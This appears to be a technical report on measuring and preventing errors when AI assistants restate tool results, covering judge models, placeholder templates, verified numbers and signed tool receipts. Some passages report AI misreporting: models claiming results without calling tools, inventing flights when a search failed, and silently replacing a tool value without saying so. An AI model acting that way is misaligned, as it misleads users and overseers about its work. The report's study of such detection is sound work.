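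| Grader | Study | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Search for words from the reference | Gurram | −0.01 |
| Judge models, 17 combinations of model and prompt | Gurram | 0.21 to 0.72 |
| Strict entailment model | Valjakka and colleagues | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, asked whether the reference supports the answer | Valjakka and colleagues | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, asked whether the answer is factually correct | Valjakka and colleagues | 0.62 to 0.78 |
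| Judge model with itemised criteria | *SkillForgeBench* | 0.90 |

GPT-5.4 improved so much because the new question matched the one the human annotators had answered, which was whether an answer was true. A true answer can include details that a short reference lacks. The entailment model rejected such answers too, so its low score doesn't show that it would fail at checking restatements.

In a restatement test, a judge asked about truth might accept an answer that is true but unfaithful to the tool result. The judge should therefore be instructed to assess only whether the tool result supports the claim.

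Some evidence also counts against using entailment models in that role. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared summaries of clinical trials with the trial records. Entailment scores correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness, and the correlation was weakest for unsupported claims. The estimate is rough because only 51 summaries were rated. Question-answering checks seem to have received less attention in recent comparisons, so their reliability for tool results is harder to judge.

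Human labels can be consistent and still wrong. Gurram's three annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), but they could compare answers only with task descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". They disagreed with Gurram's rule-based program on 18 of 85 runs. The tool record supported the program in 16 of these runs and was unclear in the other two. In eight of the disputed runs, the agent described a plausible result without calling any tool.

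The choice of grader can also change the conclusion. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% by the word search and 5.6% by the rule-based program, mostly because it rarely ran a tool.

### Small questions and large ones

The judge in *SkillForgeBench* probably did well because each decision was narrow. It disagreed with the human grader on 3.4% to 3.6% of decisions, and two runs of the judge disagreed with each other on 3.3%. Much of the disagreement with the human grader could therefore come from variation between the judge's own runs.

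Models do much worse when they have to check a long log for an unspecified error. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in half of a set of agent logs and asked 14 models whether each log contained one. Some errors distorted or omitted tool results, and others concerned planning or tool calls. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the best models reached 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Two small models trained on examples improved on similar logs but got worse on logs from another benchmark.

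A second judge can help sort the results. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) had two judge models grade texts written from structured data. The judges agreed more on the output of weaker, specially trained systems (kappas of 0.62 and 0.68) than on that of stronger, prompted ones (0.32 to 0.45). The study attributes this to both judges flagging real errors but raising different false alarms. Some drop in kappa is expected when errors are rare, but it still makes sense to have a person check claims that only one judge flags.

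### How LiveMCPBench checked its evaluator

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 95 everyday tasks with 527 tools. A judge model grades each run as a success or failure. To check the judge's accuracy, the researchers had people grade the runs of two Claude models.

The default judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with people on 78.95% of runs according to one passage of the paper and 81.05% according to others. The weakest judge, DeepSeek-R1, agreed on 58.95%. A majority vote of ten judges reached 77.89%, so voting protects against choosing a weak judge but does no better than using DeepSeek-V3 alone.

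In 45% of the default judge's errors, the judge accepted the agent's wrong assumption that it had finished the task or had information it lacked. The same could easily happen in a restatement test. The judge's instructions should say to check the answer, using only the tool result as evidence.

Vaghasiya and colleagues later found lower agreement with experts, 69%, using a weaker default judge on runs by a different agent. They also repeated the whole benchmark 23 times with the same setup, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69.4% chance of success in every run, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, so the scores varied at least as much as if no task had a stable outcome. Some of the variation comes from the agent and some from the scoring software, which by default has a model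 write new grading criteria for every run. A restatement test should use the same list of required facts in every run.

### Altered values and an audit of detectors

A developer can test whether an answer relies on the tool result by changing one value in the saved result and rerunning the prompt. If the South's orders change from 398 to 431, the new answer should use 431, and any other figure must have come from somewhere else. But a model that follows every altered value will also repeat a real tool's mistakes, as the studies of faulty tools showed.

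In October 2026, *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka) used altered values to audit automatic detectors, which label what an agent did in a run. Eight models solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. The software recorded both the true and the returned number, so the researchers could check the detectors' labels against what had happened.

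In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and its final answer was right. One detector correctly recorded that the wrong value had not spread. Another, which checks for repeated calculations, recorded no verification. Both labels were correct under the detectors' rules, but neither showed that the model had silently replaced a tool result. Such replacements made up between 10% and 85% of the wrong results that the first detector could trace, depending on the model.

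The verification detector agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs, but its kappa was only 0.29 because few runs contained any verification. Twelve of the 14 disagreements arose because the detector counts any repeated calculation as a check, even when a model is stuck in a loop.

Two more people then labelled 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing the automatic labels. Their kappa with each other was also 0.29, so the disagreement comes partly from the question itself, because it is often unclear from a log whether a model verified something. Both annotators and the detector agreed on all 40 runs about whether the final answer was correct. A question like "Does the table give 412 as the North's number of paid orders?" is similarly easy to answer.

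Results also depend on the detector's version. After Adeniji and colleagues improved the detector that tracks wrong values, the number of undecided cases for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra fell from 56 of 155 to 6 on the same runs.

Comparisons that use altered values can also be biased, because a model that struggles makes more tool calls and so receives more wrong results. For Nemotron, runs with a wrong result were about 26 percentage points less accurate than runs without one. Whether the first result was wrong was random, and comparing runs on that alone reduced the gap to 8.4 points. A test with saved results avoids this problem because the developer decides which answers get an altered value.

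How much a model relies on a calculator is weak evidence of how much it relies on a database. In a second task, five models looked up molecular properties, which they couldn't work out themselves. They used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 traceable cases (97%).

### Repeated runs and clustered answers

Measuring restatement errors takes more than one answer per question, even at a temperature of 0, because a model can be right on one run and wrong on the next. Adeniji and colleagues ran the same questions twice at that setting. Mistral Large 3 was right both times or wrong both times on 511 of 516 questions. gpt-oss-20b was consistent in this way on 398 of 432, so about 8% of its results changed.

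But ten answers to each of 30 questions are not 300 independent answers. If a table confuses the model once, it will probably do so again. With *N* answers in all, *m* per question and a correlation of *ρ* between answers to the same question, the test is worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. For *N* = 300, *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, that is about 55. New questions therefore add more information than further repeats.

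A bootstrap by question accounts for similarity between answers to the same question. Software draws questions at random, with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question together and recalculates the error rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true rate. In the audit, a wrong first result lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-31B by 5.2 points. Treating the two runs of each question as independent gave a range of 0.9 to 11.3 points. Resampling by question gave a range of −0.1 to 11.0 points, so the true effect could be zero.

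The grader's own errors call for another correction. If it flags a share *q* of all answers, catches a share *s* of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, the true error rate is

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a judge flags 5% of answers, catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones. The true error rate is then about 2.6%, and fewer than half of the flagged answers are faulty. To estimate the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, people have to check a random sample of the answers that passed as well as the flagged ones, because checking only flagged answers reveals false alarms but not the errors the judge missed.

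### What a clean test proves

Suppose a test finds no errors at all. If the true share of faulty answers is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 300 answers, *p* is about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*.

| Independent answers with no errors | True error rate could still be |
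|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day could therefore pass a test of 300 and still give about 100 faulty answers daily. The same caution applies to graders. In the audit, the detector for correct final answers matched the first reviewer on all 67 runs, but the true agreement rate could still be as low as 94.6% by the slightly stricter standard the researchers used.

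The 1% limit also requires a grader that catches every faulty answer. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 2%. If the 300 answers are five answers to each of 60 questions, and the five always succeed or fail together, the test has only 60 independent results and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%.

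## Inserting values by program

Several designs have software copy values or passages from the tool result, so the model can't miscopy them. The model chooses what to show and writes the text around it. These designs prevent most copying errors, but the model can still choose the wrong item or say something false about the right one.

### Sending the table straight to the screen

In the simplest design, direct delivery, software displays the tool result on the user's screen as a table or card. The travel assistant that Hoang studied does this with server-sent events, a web standard that lets a server push labelled messages to a browser over one open connection. One label marks the model's text and another marks the flight records, which the browser displays as a table.

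In Hoang's first study, the table filled in by program matched the source in every field, while the model-written versions had errors in 11–13% of cells. The wait for an answer was also 3.8 times shorter than with a Markdown table, probably because the model no longer had to generate the rows.

The 100% follows from the design, since software that copies a record unchanged gets every field right unless it has a bug. It applies only to the table, so in the orders example the manager could still see a correct table with the false sentence "The North had 412 customers" underneath. The software must also display the note that the East has not loaded, or the table itself will be misleading.

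Hoang's assistant limits what the model can get wrong by giving it only the search terms and the number of flights found. When the user asks for afternoon departures, the model writes a filter request, and ordinary code applies it to the stored records. Hoang's follow-up study, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, compared this design with one in which the model filters and rewrites the table itself. Each percentage below is the share of 339 answers that were fully correct.

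| Model | Software delivers the rows | Model writes the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 45.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 17.4% |

Direct delivery falls short of 100% here because the model still has to translate the user's request into a filter. Flash failed 26 times with direct delivery, and in 22 of those cases it wrote the wrong filter. The user then sees real flights with exact values, but for a different request. This misleads the user even though the error is in the tool call rather than the restatement.

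The two designs also differ in that direct delivery filters the original records each time, while the model that writes its own tables often works from an earlier, faulty one. This can't explain the whole gap, because the gap already appears at the first filter request, before the model has written any table. On first filter requests with 100 rows, direct delivery was right in all 18 runs, while Flash's own tables were right in one. One weakness of the study is that the correct answers came from the same filter code that the assistant uses, so a bug in that code would count only against the model-written tables. Another is that Hoang works for the company that runs the assistant.

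Direct delivery was cheaper for all but the smallest tables. It cost about $0.012 per correct answer at any table size. For tables of more than 100 rows, a correct model-written answer cost about $2.53, though that estimate is based on only one correct answer. Flash with direct delivery was also more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro writing its own tables, and cost a twelfth as much.

Direct delivery also makes failures easier to see. In some runs with an early version of the prompt, the search never ran. When asked for flights from London to Rome under 10,800 points, the model that wrote its own tables invented two plausible flights and kept filtering them for the rest of the conversation. Direct delivery showed an empty table instead.

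Even so, none of the six agent frameworks whose documentation Hoang checked in July 2026 delivers results this way by default. Developers who use this method seem to have adopted it for display reasons.

### Placeholders for single values

Direct delivery doesn't help with a sentence such as "The North had 412 paid orders", because the value belongs inside the text. For that, software can fill in a template. Developers have written templates by hand since the 1980s, but Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had the model write them. Their method, SymGen, would handle the orders like this:

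1. Software gives the model the tool result as named fields. For example, `north.orders` contains 412 and `north.value` contains €184,250.
2. The model writes "The North had `{north.orders}` paid orders worth `{north.value}`."
3. Software replaces each placeholder with the contents of its field, so the user reads "The North had 412 paid orders worth €184,250."
4. The screen links each inserted value to its field, so the user can point at 412 and see where it came from.

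The model can no longer turn €184,250 into €148,250, because it never writes the digits. It can still make other mistakes.

| What the model writes | What the user reads | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The North's orders were worth `{south.value}`. | The North's orders were worth €171,900. | An exact copy of the South's value |
| The North had `{north.orders}` customers. | The North had 412 customers. | The right field with the wrong label |
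| Most of the value, `{north.value}`, came from the North. | Most of the value, €184,250, came from the North. | A correct figure in a false claim |
| The East's orders were worth `{east.value}`. | The East's orders were worth undefined. | No such field, but the user can see that something is wrong |

Placeholders seldom pointed to the wrong field in the 2023 tests. Three of the researchers checked summaries of 20 basketball games and found that 99.5% of GPT-4's placeholders and 99.8% of GPT-3.5's pointed to the correct field. A simple program that matched the numbers in a finished text to fields with the same value was right only 35–46% of the time, because the same small numbers appear in many fields of a basketball score sheet. At 99.5% accuracy, about 14% of summaries with 30 placeholders would still contain at least one wrong field, assuming the errors were independent.

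Links did not help readers find these errors in a study with 60 people. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues swapped one placeholder in some of the summaries for another whose value differed by at most 2, and participants judged summaries with and without links. They were 20% faster with links, which is useful for a busy reader. They also felt 5% more confident, though nothing in the results justified it.

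Placeholders had a mixed effect on the prose, as measured by BLEU, which scores similarity to reference texts. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4's biographies of fictional people scored higher with placeholders (33.3) than without (30.1). Its basketball summaries, with one example in the prompt, scored lower with placeholders (7.0) than without (9.1). Up to 4% of the texts in a test had a placeholder that the software couldn't fill. These are old models, and newer ones probably handle the notation better.

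Placeholders should also stop a model from replacing a returned value with something it learned in training. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this by changing facts in the records of famous scientists and having GPT-3.5 write obituaries from them. Placeholders hardly changed the share of facts that could be recovered correctly from the text, which was 71.8% with them and 69.1% without. With two examples in the prompt, the share was 78.6% with placeholders and 79.3% without. The test is weak because it counts omitted facts as errors and because GPT-3.5 also recovered the facts from the text.

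A later design, described for statistical reports in *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), takes the choice of field away from the model. A program first sets each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength. Software then writes everything that contains a number, and the model adds only short linking paragraphs. A wrong field can therefore come only from the program or its data. This probably makes the design less flexible, since the report can contain only the kinds of claim that its developers planned for.

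### Quoting passages by software

When the tool result is prose, software can quote it. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for research papers in which a model marks the relevant parts of each retrieved passage and software returns exactly those words. The paper's title includes the term "hallucination-free", which is fair if it refers only to the wording.

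Choosing the right words is harder. The researchers hand-marked the relevant text in 100 query-passage pairs. The best system, a small model trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 53.6 out of 100 for the words it selected, and the best general language model reached 48.7. Some of the shortfall arises because the task is subjective. For one query, the researchers kept only a 92-character sentence from a passage of about 4,700 characters, but kept three quarters of another passage.

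An exact quotation can therefore still mislead. A system could quote "Fuel use fell by 6%" from the passage about bus drivers and leave out the warning about milder weather that follows the comma.

Claude's citation feature partly avoids this because it quotes whole sentences. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits a text document into sentences, the model outputs references to them, and software returns the sentences it referred to. The quotation about fuel would then include the weather, but it would omit that the test covered 40 buses at one depot, because that is in the previous sentence.

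An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Citations* describes the references as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers". Valid pointers rule out invented quotations, but the quoted sentence may still not support the model's claim. The feature doesn't guarantee a citation for every value, so Anthropic tells developers to check for missing ones. A prompt that asks only for JSON may produce few citations or none.

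### What an enforced format guarantees

An enforced format, or schema, does not do the same job as these designs, although developers sometimes expect it to. A field that accepts any positive number will accept both €184,250 and €148,250, even if only one matches the tool's output.

A developer could go further and permit only the values that the tool returned, by listing them in the schema. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 listed values per schema, which is enough for many results. The list would rule out €148,250, but the South's €171,900 would still pass, as it does with a wrong placeholder.

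A schema can even make errors more likely. OpenAI requires the model to fill every field, and warns that the model may invent content when the input doesn't fit the schema. If the shop's schema required a number for each of four regions, the model would have to write one for the East. Allowing an empty value, which OpenAI supports, solves this problem.

With very small models, enforcing the format can also make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid format, whether the software enforced it or the prompt asked for it, but 91.5% of the entries were correct with prompting and only 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all of the extra errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. The test concerns tool calls, not restatements, and one of Ray's other small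 models did better with enforcement. Enforcement made no difference on average in Hoang's flight tables, so the harm may be limited to models with little capacity.

*Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes how a Microsoft team summarising the logs of industrial work shifts moved the copying of log data from the model into software. In the team's first version, the model wrote the whole summary as JSON. Every summary was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. An enforced schema could have made the sections appear, but the model would still have determined their contents.

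The team checked whether each value in the summary already existed in the log. More than half did, including times, severity levels and operators' descriptions, and software now copies those. The model only sorts and classifies the entries. It identifies each one by its ID number so the software can attach the classification to the original record. If the model returns a severity level that differs from the log, the software ignores it and records the discrepancy.

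On 15 invented logs, the share of summaries with every required section rose from 0% to 47%, and then to 100% after the team made the software add a statement when there was nothing to report. The copied fields always matched the log. Microsoft gives no comparable figure for the model's classifications, and the model could still put an entry in the wrong section even when its details are copied correctly.

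### What these designs cost

Text from a fixed template can sound stiff or go wrong in unplanned cases, such as "1 orders" or "sales rose by −3%". A model that writes its own placeholders can avoid this, because it has the values in its context and can choose "fell". But software inserts a value exactly as the tool stored it, so someone has to write rules that turn "2026-08-14T13:05" into a time people can read. Models that write out the values themselves usually reformat them without being asked, and sometimes make mistakes.

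Values that aren't in the result must be calculated. SymGen lets the model put a formula in the placeholder, such as `{north.value / north.orders}` for the average order in the North, and software calculates the value, about €447. This helps with large numbers. On 200 school maths problems with large numbers substituted, GPT-4 solved 75.0% with SymGen, 64.0% when it did the arithmetic in ordinary text, and 79.5% when it wrote a whole program.

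The software can't check whether the model chose the right formula. The sum of the three regions' sales is €386,630, but the model may still present it as the total for all regions. Formulas and placeholders also make writing harder for weak models. On 32 questions about company finances, with no examples in the prompt, requiring placeholders lowered the share of acceptable answers from 94% to 66% for GPT-3.5 and from 94% to 88% for GPT-4.

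Direct delivery doesn't work for phone calls, since the caller has no screen. Software can still insert values into the text before a speech program reads it aloud, but nobody can follow 48 flights by ear. The assistant has to pick two or three, and the caller hears only what it says about them, with no table to check it against.

Very large results cause a similar problem on a screen. The archive search for 1920 had 4,772 matches, and few users would read such a list. A query can compute the number of documents or find the oldest one, and software can insert the result. But if users ask what the documents say about food shortages, no field contains the answer, so the model has to write it and software can only check it afterwards.

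## Checking an answer against the tool log

Software can compare the model's answer with the tool log before the user reads it. The model must not be able to edit the log, because it could then change the record to match a false answer. The software also needs to know which log entry each statement refers to. This is difficult because a number such as 412 in a sentence doesn't show where it came from.

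Two designs have the model supply this information. Proof-Carrying Numbers, from the World Bank, checks single figures, and NabaOS checks whole statements.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Unlike a placeholder system, the design by Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, leaves the digits to the model. Software then decides which numbers get a check mark:

1. The tool returns each value in a record with an ID, an indicator, an entity, a time, a unit and details such as the dataset version. (Solatorio calls this record a claim.)
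2. The model writes the answer and puts a tag with the record's ID around each number.
3. A verifier looks up the record and compares the number with the stored value, using a rule that the developer has chosen.
4. The renderer, the code that draws the answer on the screen, adds a check mark to numbers that pass and a warning to tagged numbers that fail. Numbers without a tag appear without a mark.

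In Solatorio's demonstration, a user asks how much the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The database returns 5.69201612823412% with the ID 0328, and the model answers 5.69%. The software flags the answer because the demonstration requires an exact match. This is a false alarm, since 5.69% is correctly rounded, and developers can avoid it by choosing one of the looser matching rules.

| Rule | A number passes if | Example |
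|---|---|---|
| Exact | It equals the stored value | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounding | It and the stored value round to the same number | 6 for 5.7, at whole numbers |
| Scale | It equals the stored value after multiplication by a permitted factor | "184.25 thousand" for 184,250 |
| Tolerance | It is within a set margin and comes with a word such as "about" | "About 6" for 5.7, with a margin of 0.5 |

### What the check mark guarantees

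Solatorio proves that the software marks a number only if a matching record exists, and that it always marks a tagged number that satisfies the rule. Both results follow almost directly from how the verifier works. The first means that if the shop's database returned nothing for the East, the model could not get a check mark for an invented total by making up an ID.

The rounding rule is too lenient because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. When rounding to whole numbers, the stored 5.7 and a false 5.6 both become 6, so the check accepts 5.6. It would accept any answer from 5.5 to just under 6.5. A better rule would round only the stored value, to as many decimal places as the answer shows, and then require an exact match. Under that rule, 5.7 and 6 would still pass, but 5.6 would fail.

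The scale rule has a similar gap. As written, it accepts 184.25 for 184,250 even if the answer never says "thousand".

Solatorio also states that relaxing a policy can't remove a check mark. This is true only if the looser policy still accepts every number the stricter one accepts. Suppose the stored value is 5.46 and the model writes 5.5. If the policy rounds both to one decimal, they match at 5.5 and the number passes. If a looser policy rounds both to whole numbers, the stored value becomes 5 and the model's number becomes 6, so it fails.

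The most serious gap is that the rules compare only the values, after converting units, and don't check the country, indicator or year in each record. If the model writes "Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7% in 2024" and tags the number with the ID of the Philippines' record, the number still gets a check mark. "The North had 412 customers" would also pass. The interface can show the record's details when a user points at a number, which would reveal the mistake about Vietnam, but a check mark probably makes users less likely to look.

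The guarantee also depends on the model tagging its numbers. Solatorio writes that "early experiments" suggest "reasonable recall", but gives no figure for how often models do this. The theorems would still hold if a model tagged almost nothing, but users would see hardly any check marks. The protocol doesn't yet cover calculated values such as totals, and it can't detect a missing row, because there is no number to check.

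The World Bank has since released *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* as a set of open-source packages with ready-made interface components. The checks are an optional feature of the chatbot described in the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot*. In a blog post, the World Bank advises readers to treat unmarked numbers with caution, which is practical only if most correct numbers get a mark.

### Tool receipts

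*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, which keeps a signed receipt for every tool call. Zero-knowledge proofs can show cryptographically that a particular model produced an output, but Basu points out that they can take minutes per answer and that a model can run exactly as designed and still write something false.

A NabaOS receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, the time and duration of the call, the number of results and some extracted facts, such as the sender of an email. It also contains hashes of the tool's input and output, a hash being a short code that changes if the data changes. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. An answer then goes through six stages:

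1. The user makes a request.
2. The software runs the tool and creates the receipt.
3. It sends the model the tool result, the receipt's ID and an instruction to label each claim.
4. The model writes the answer and labels each claim with a type and a receipt ID.
5. The software checks the claims against the receipts.
6. The user receives the answer with a trust level, from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

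The types of claim come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified sources of knowledge.

| Type of claim | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The count and facts match the receipt |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | The emails behind the inference exist |
| Comparison | "This month was busier than last month" | Whether the comparison is valid, though Basu gives no procedure |
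| Outside source | "Rates should rise, according to Reuters" | A tool fetched the source |
| Absence | "No emails matched" | The tool returned no results |
| No evidence | An opinion | Nothing, and the software flags the claim |

Several of these checks are weak because they can pass unsupported claims. The model could label "most of the value came from the North" as an inference, and the claim would pass because the figure for the North exists. A claim about Reuters would pass if the log shows a fetched page, whatever the page says. "The document never mentions it" would pass even if the search covered only part of the document, as the historical archive search did.

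Models also sometimes omit the labels. Claude supplied them in about 92% of answers, GPT-4 in 88% and open models in 85%. If an answer has no labels, NabaOS treats all of it as ungrounded, although it can still catch some errors, such as a wrong count.

The signature formula Basu lists covers only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the log could therefore change 3 results to 5, or alter the extracted facts, and the signature would remain valid, even though Basu's text says that changing the result count would invalidate it. The hash of the output would expose the change only if someone had kept the original output and counted again. Adding the result count and the extracted facts to the formula would fix this.

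Comparing the answer with the log matters more for catching restatement errors than the signature does, and it would work just as well with an ordinary log that the model can't edit. The agent framework ZeroClaw has adopted receipts, and ZeroClaw Labs' *Module tool_receipts* describes them as proof that a tool ran, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. According to ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts*, all conversations in one running process share a key, so the signature alone can't show which conversation a receipt belongs to.

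A genuine receipt can therefore end up attached to the wrong statement. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes receipts that link the exact statement to the source passage, the version of the source and the steps that produced the statement. A program can then detect if someone has moved a citation or log entry from one statement to another, but this check does not establish whether the passage supports the statement.

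### The 1,800 test scenarios

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented agent answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a planted error, 200 of each type. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative, a trained classifier, caught 68% of the errors and had a 10% false alarm rate.

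| Planted error | Caught by NabaOS |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a changed sender | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct observation | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Because the six types are equally common, the overall rate should be the average of their rates, which is about 87%, not 91%. The results by language cover the same 1,200 errors but average 90.8%. Basu doesn't explain the discrepancy. It matters little in practice, but one of the published results must be wrong or come from a different set of answers.

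Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones. The test also has no answers that leave out a row or a warning, except for answers that falsely report finding nothing.

### How many alarms are correct

Two-thirds of the answers in the benchmark are faulty, but the share should be far lower in most real systems. If 5% of answers are faulty and the check performs as it did on the benchmark, then out of 10,000 answers it catches 455 of the 500 faulty ones and also flags 380 of the 9,500 good ones. Only 54% of those 835 flags are correct.

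In general, if *p* is the share of faulty answers, *s* the share of them that the check catches and *f* the share of good answers it flags, then

share of correct alarms = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Share of answers that are faulty | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 67% (as in the benchmark) | 98% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 19% |

Using a catch rate of 87% instead of 91% lowers the share of correct alarms only from 54% to 53%. The false-alarm rate matters much more. Halving it to 2% would raise the share to about 71%. The check is still useful at the original rates, because only about 0.5% of the answers that pass are faulty, compared with 5% of answers before the check.

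Measured results for other checkers are no better. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from stored knowledge. A smaller model then checked each claim against retrieved passages from medical guidelines. This step is similar to checking an answer against a tool log, although the errors were not restatement errors because the first model never saw the guidelines. Only 284 of the 606 flagged claims (47%) were real errors. The guidelines supported another 235.

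Adding a second model helped somewhat. GPT-5.4, given the same passages, agreed with 383 of the 606 alarms, and 234 of those (61%) were real errors. Acting only when both models agreed would have removed many false alarms but missed 50 real errors that the first checker caught.

Software can also skip answers that don't need checking. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running models, describes HaluGate, which first classifies the user's request and looks for unsupported words in the answer only if the request calls for facts. The classifier was right 96.4% of the time in validation. But its training examples label programming tasks as needing no check, so HaluGate might skip the work reports of coding agents, which FaithDetector does check.

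### Blocking, warning, rewriting or showing the result

With so many false alarms, the right response depends on what happens when the alarm is wrong as well as when it is right.

| Response | If the alarm is correct | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | The user avoids the error but gets no answer | The user loses a good answer |
| Add a warning | The user can check, if they notice it | The user doubts a good answer |
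| Rewrite the answer | The error may disappear | A true statement may become false |
| Show the tool result | The user can see the correct value | The user sees some extra data |

NabaOS lets developers choose whether to block an answer, warn about it or pass it on, with stricter settings for uses such as trading. In the example with 5% faulty answers, blocking stops 455 faulty answers and 380 good ones, which is worthwhile if a faulty answer does at least as much harm as a missing one. If only 1% of answers are faulty, blocking stops 91 faulty answers and 396 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a faulty answer does more than four times as much harm as a missing one.

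### What rewriting repairs and breaks

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), a detector flagged 916 answers from *RAGTruth*, and a second model picked out claims that the source didn't seem to support. Software then repaired the answers by deleting those claims, replacing them with text from the source, or having a small model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed another check, the software fell back on a simpler repair.

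| Repair | Text kept | Answers judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | About 75% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 70.5% |

The percentages in the last column come from the verdicts of Llama-3.1-70B and are too high. The same judge flagged unsupported content in 78.4% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Two other judges gave very different percentages but ranked the repairs in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

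Deletion has an advantage on this measure because it shortens the answer, but it can also remove supported details. One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the 15 years but not the date. Deletion removed both, while a rewrite kept the 15 years. Replacement can go wrong in other ways. In a restaurant description, the software replaced an unsupported claim about the atmosphere with the source's complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming".

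False alarms caused many needless edits. Of the flagged claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare with human annotations, only 40% were unsupported. The software edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that annotators had marked as clean, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the study can't show how many.

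Rewriting can also introduce errors. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite flagged claims up to three times, until the checker stopped flagging them. After they grouped repeated claims together, rewriting had fully corrected 38 of 59 real errors. But it also turned 15 of 75 claims that the checker had flagged by mistake into false ones. Of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers, rewriting had introduced 17 (35%).

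Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors the checker was still flagging, so the true rate is probably higher. A doctor reviewed 100 claims the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 across 1,920 answers. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 95 to 963, but even the low end is nearly twice the 49 errors in the published count.

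If a misreported figure's tag points to the right record, software can insert the stored value, often without the need for a rewrite. Rewriting makes more sense for errors in prose, such as a missing "may", that can't be fixed by copying a value from a field.

### Do users notice marks and open sources?

A warning helps only if users notice it and respond sensibly. Most evidence on whether they do is indirect, because it concerns confidence labels and source links rather than marks that show whether a figure matches a tool log.

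People seem to check less than they report. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), *When Should I Trust This?*, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, observed 12 students as they used nine chat systems and judged the accuracy of the answers. The students seldom used the references, even though they were judging accuracy. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where students pointed at about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is small, but the low rates across all nine systems suggest that a link alone won't get many users to check.

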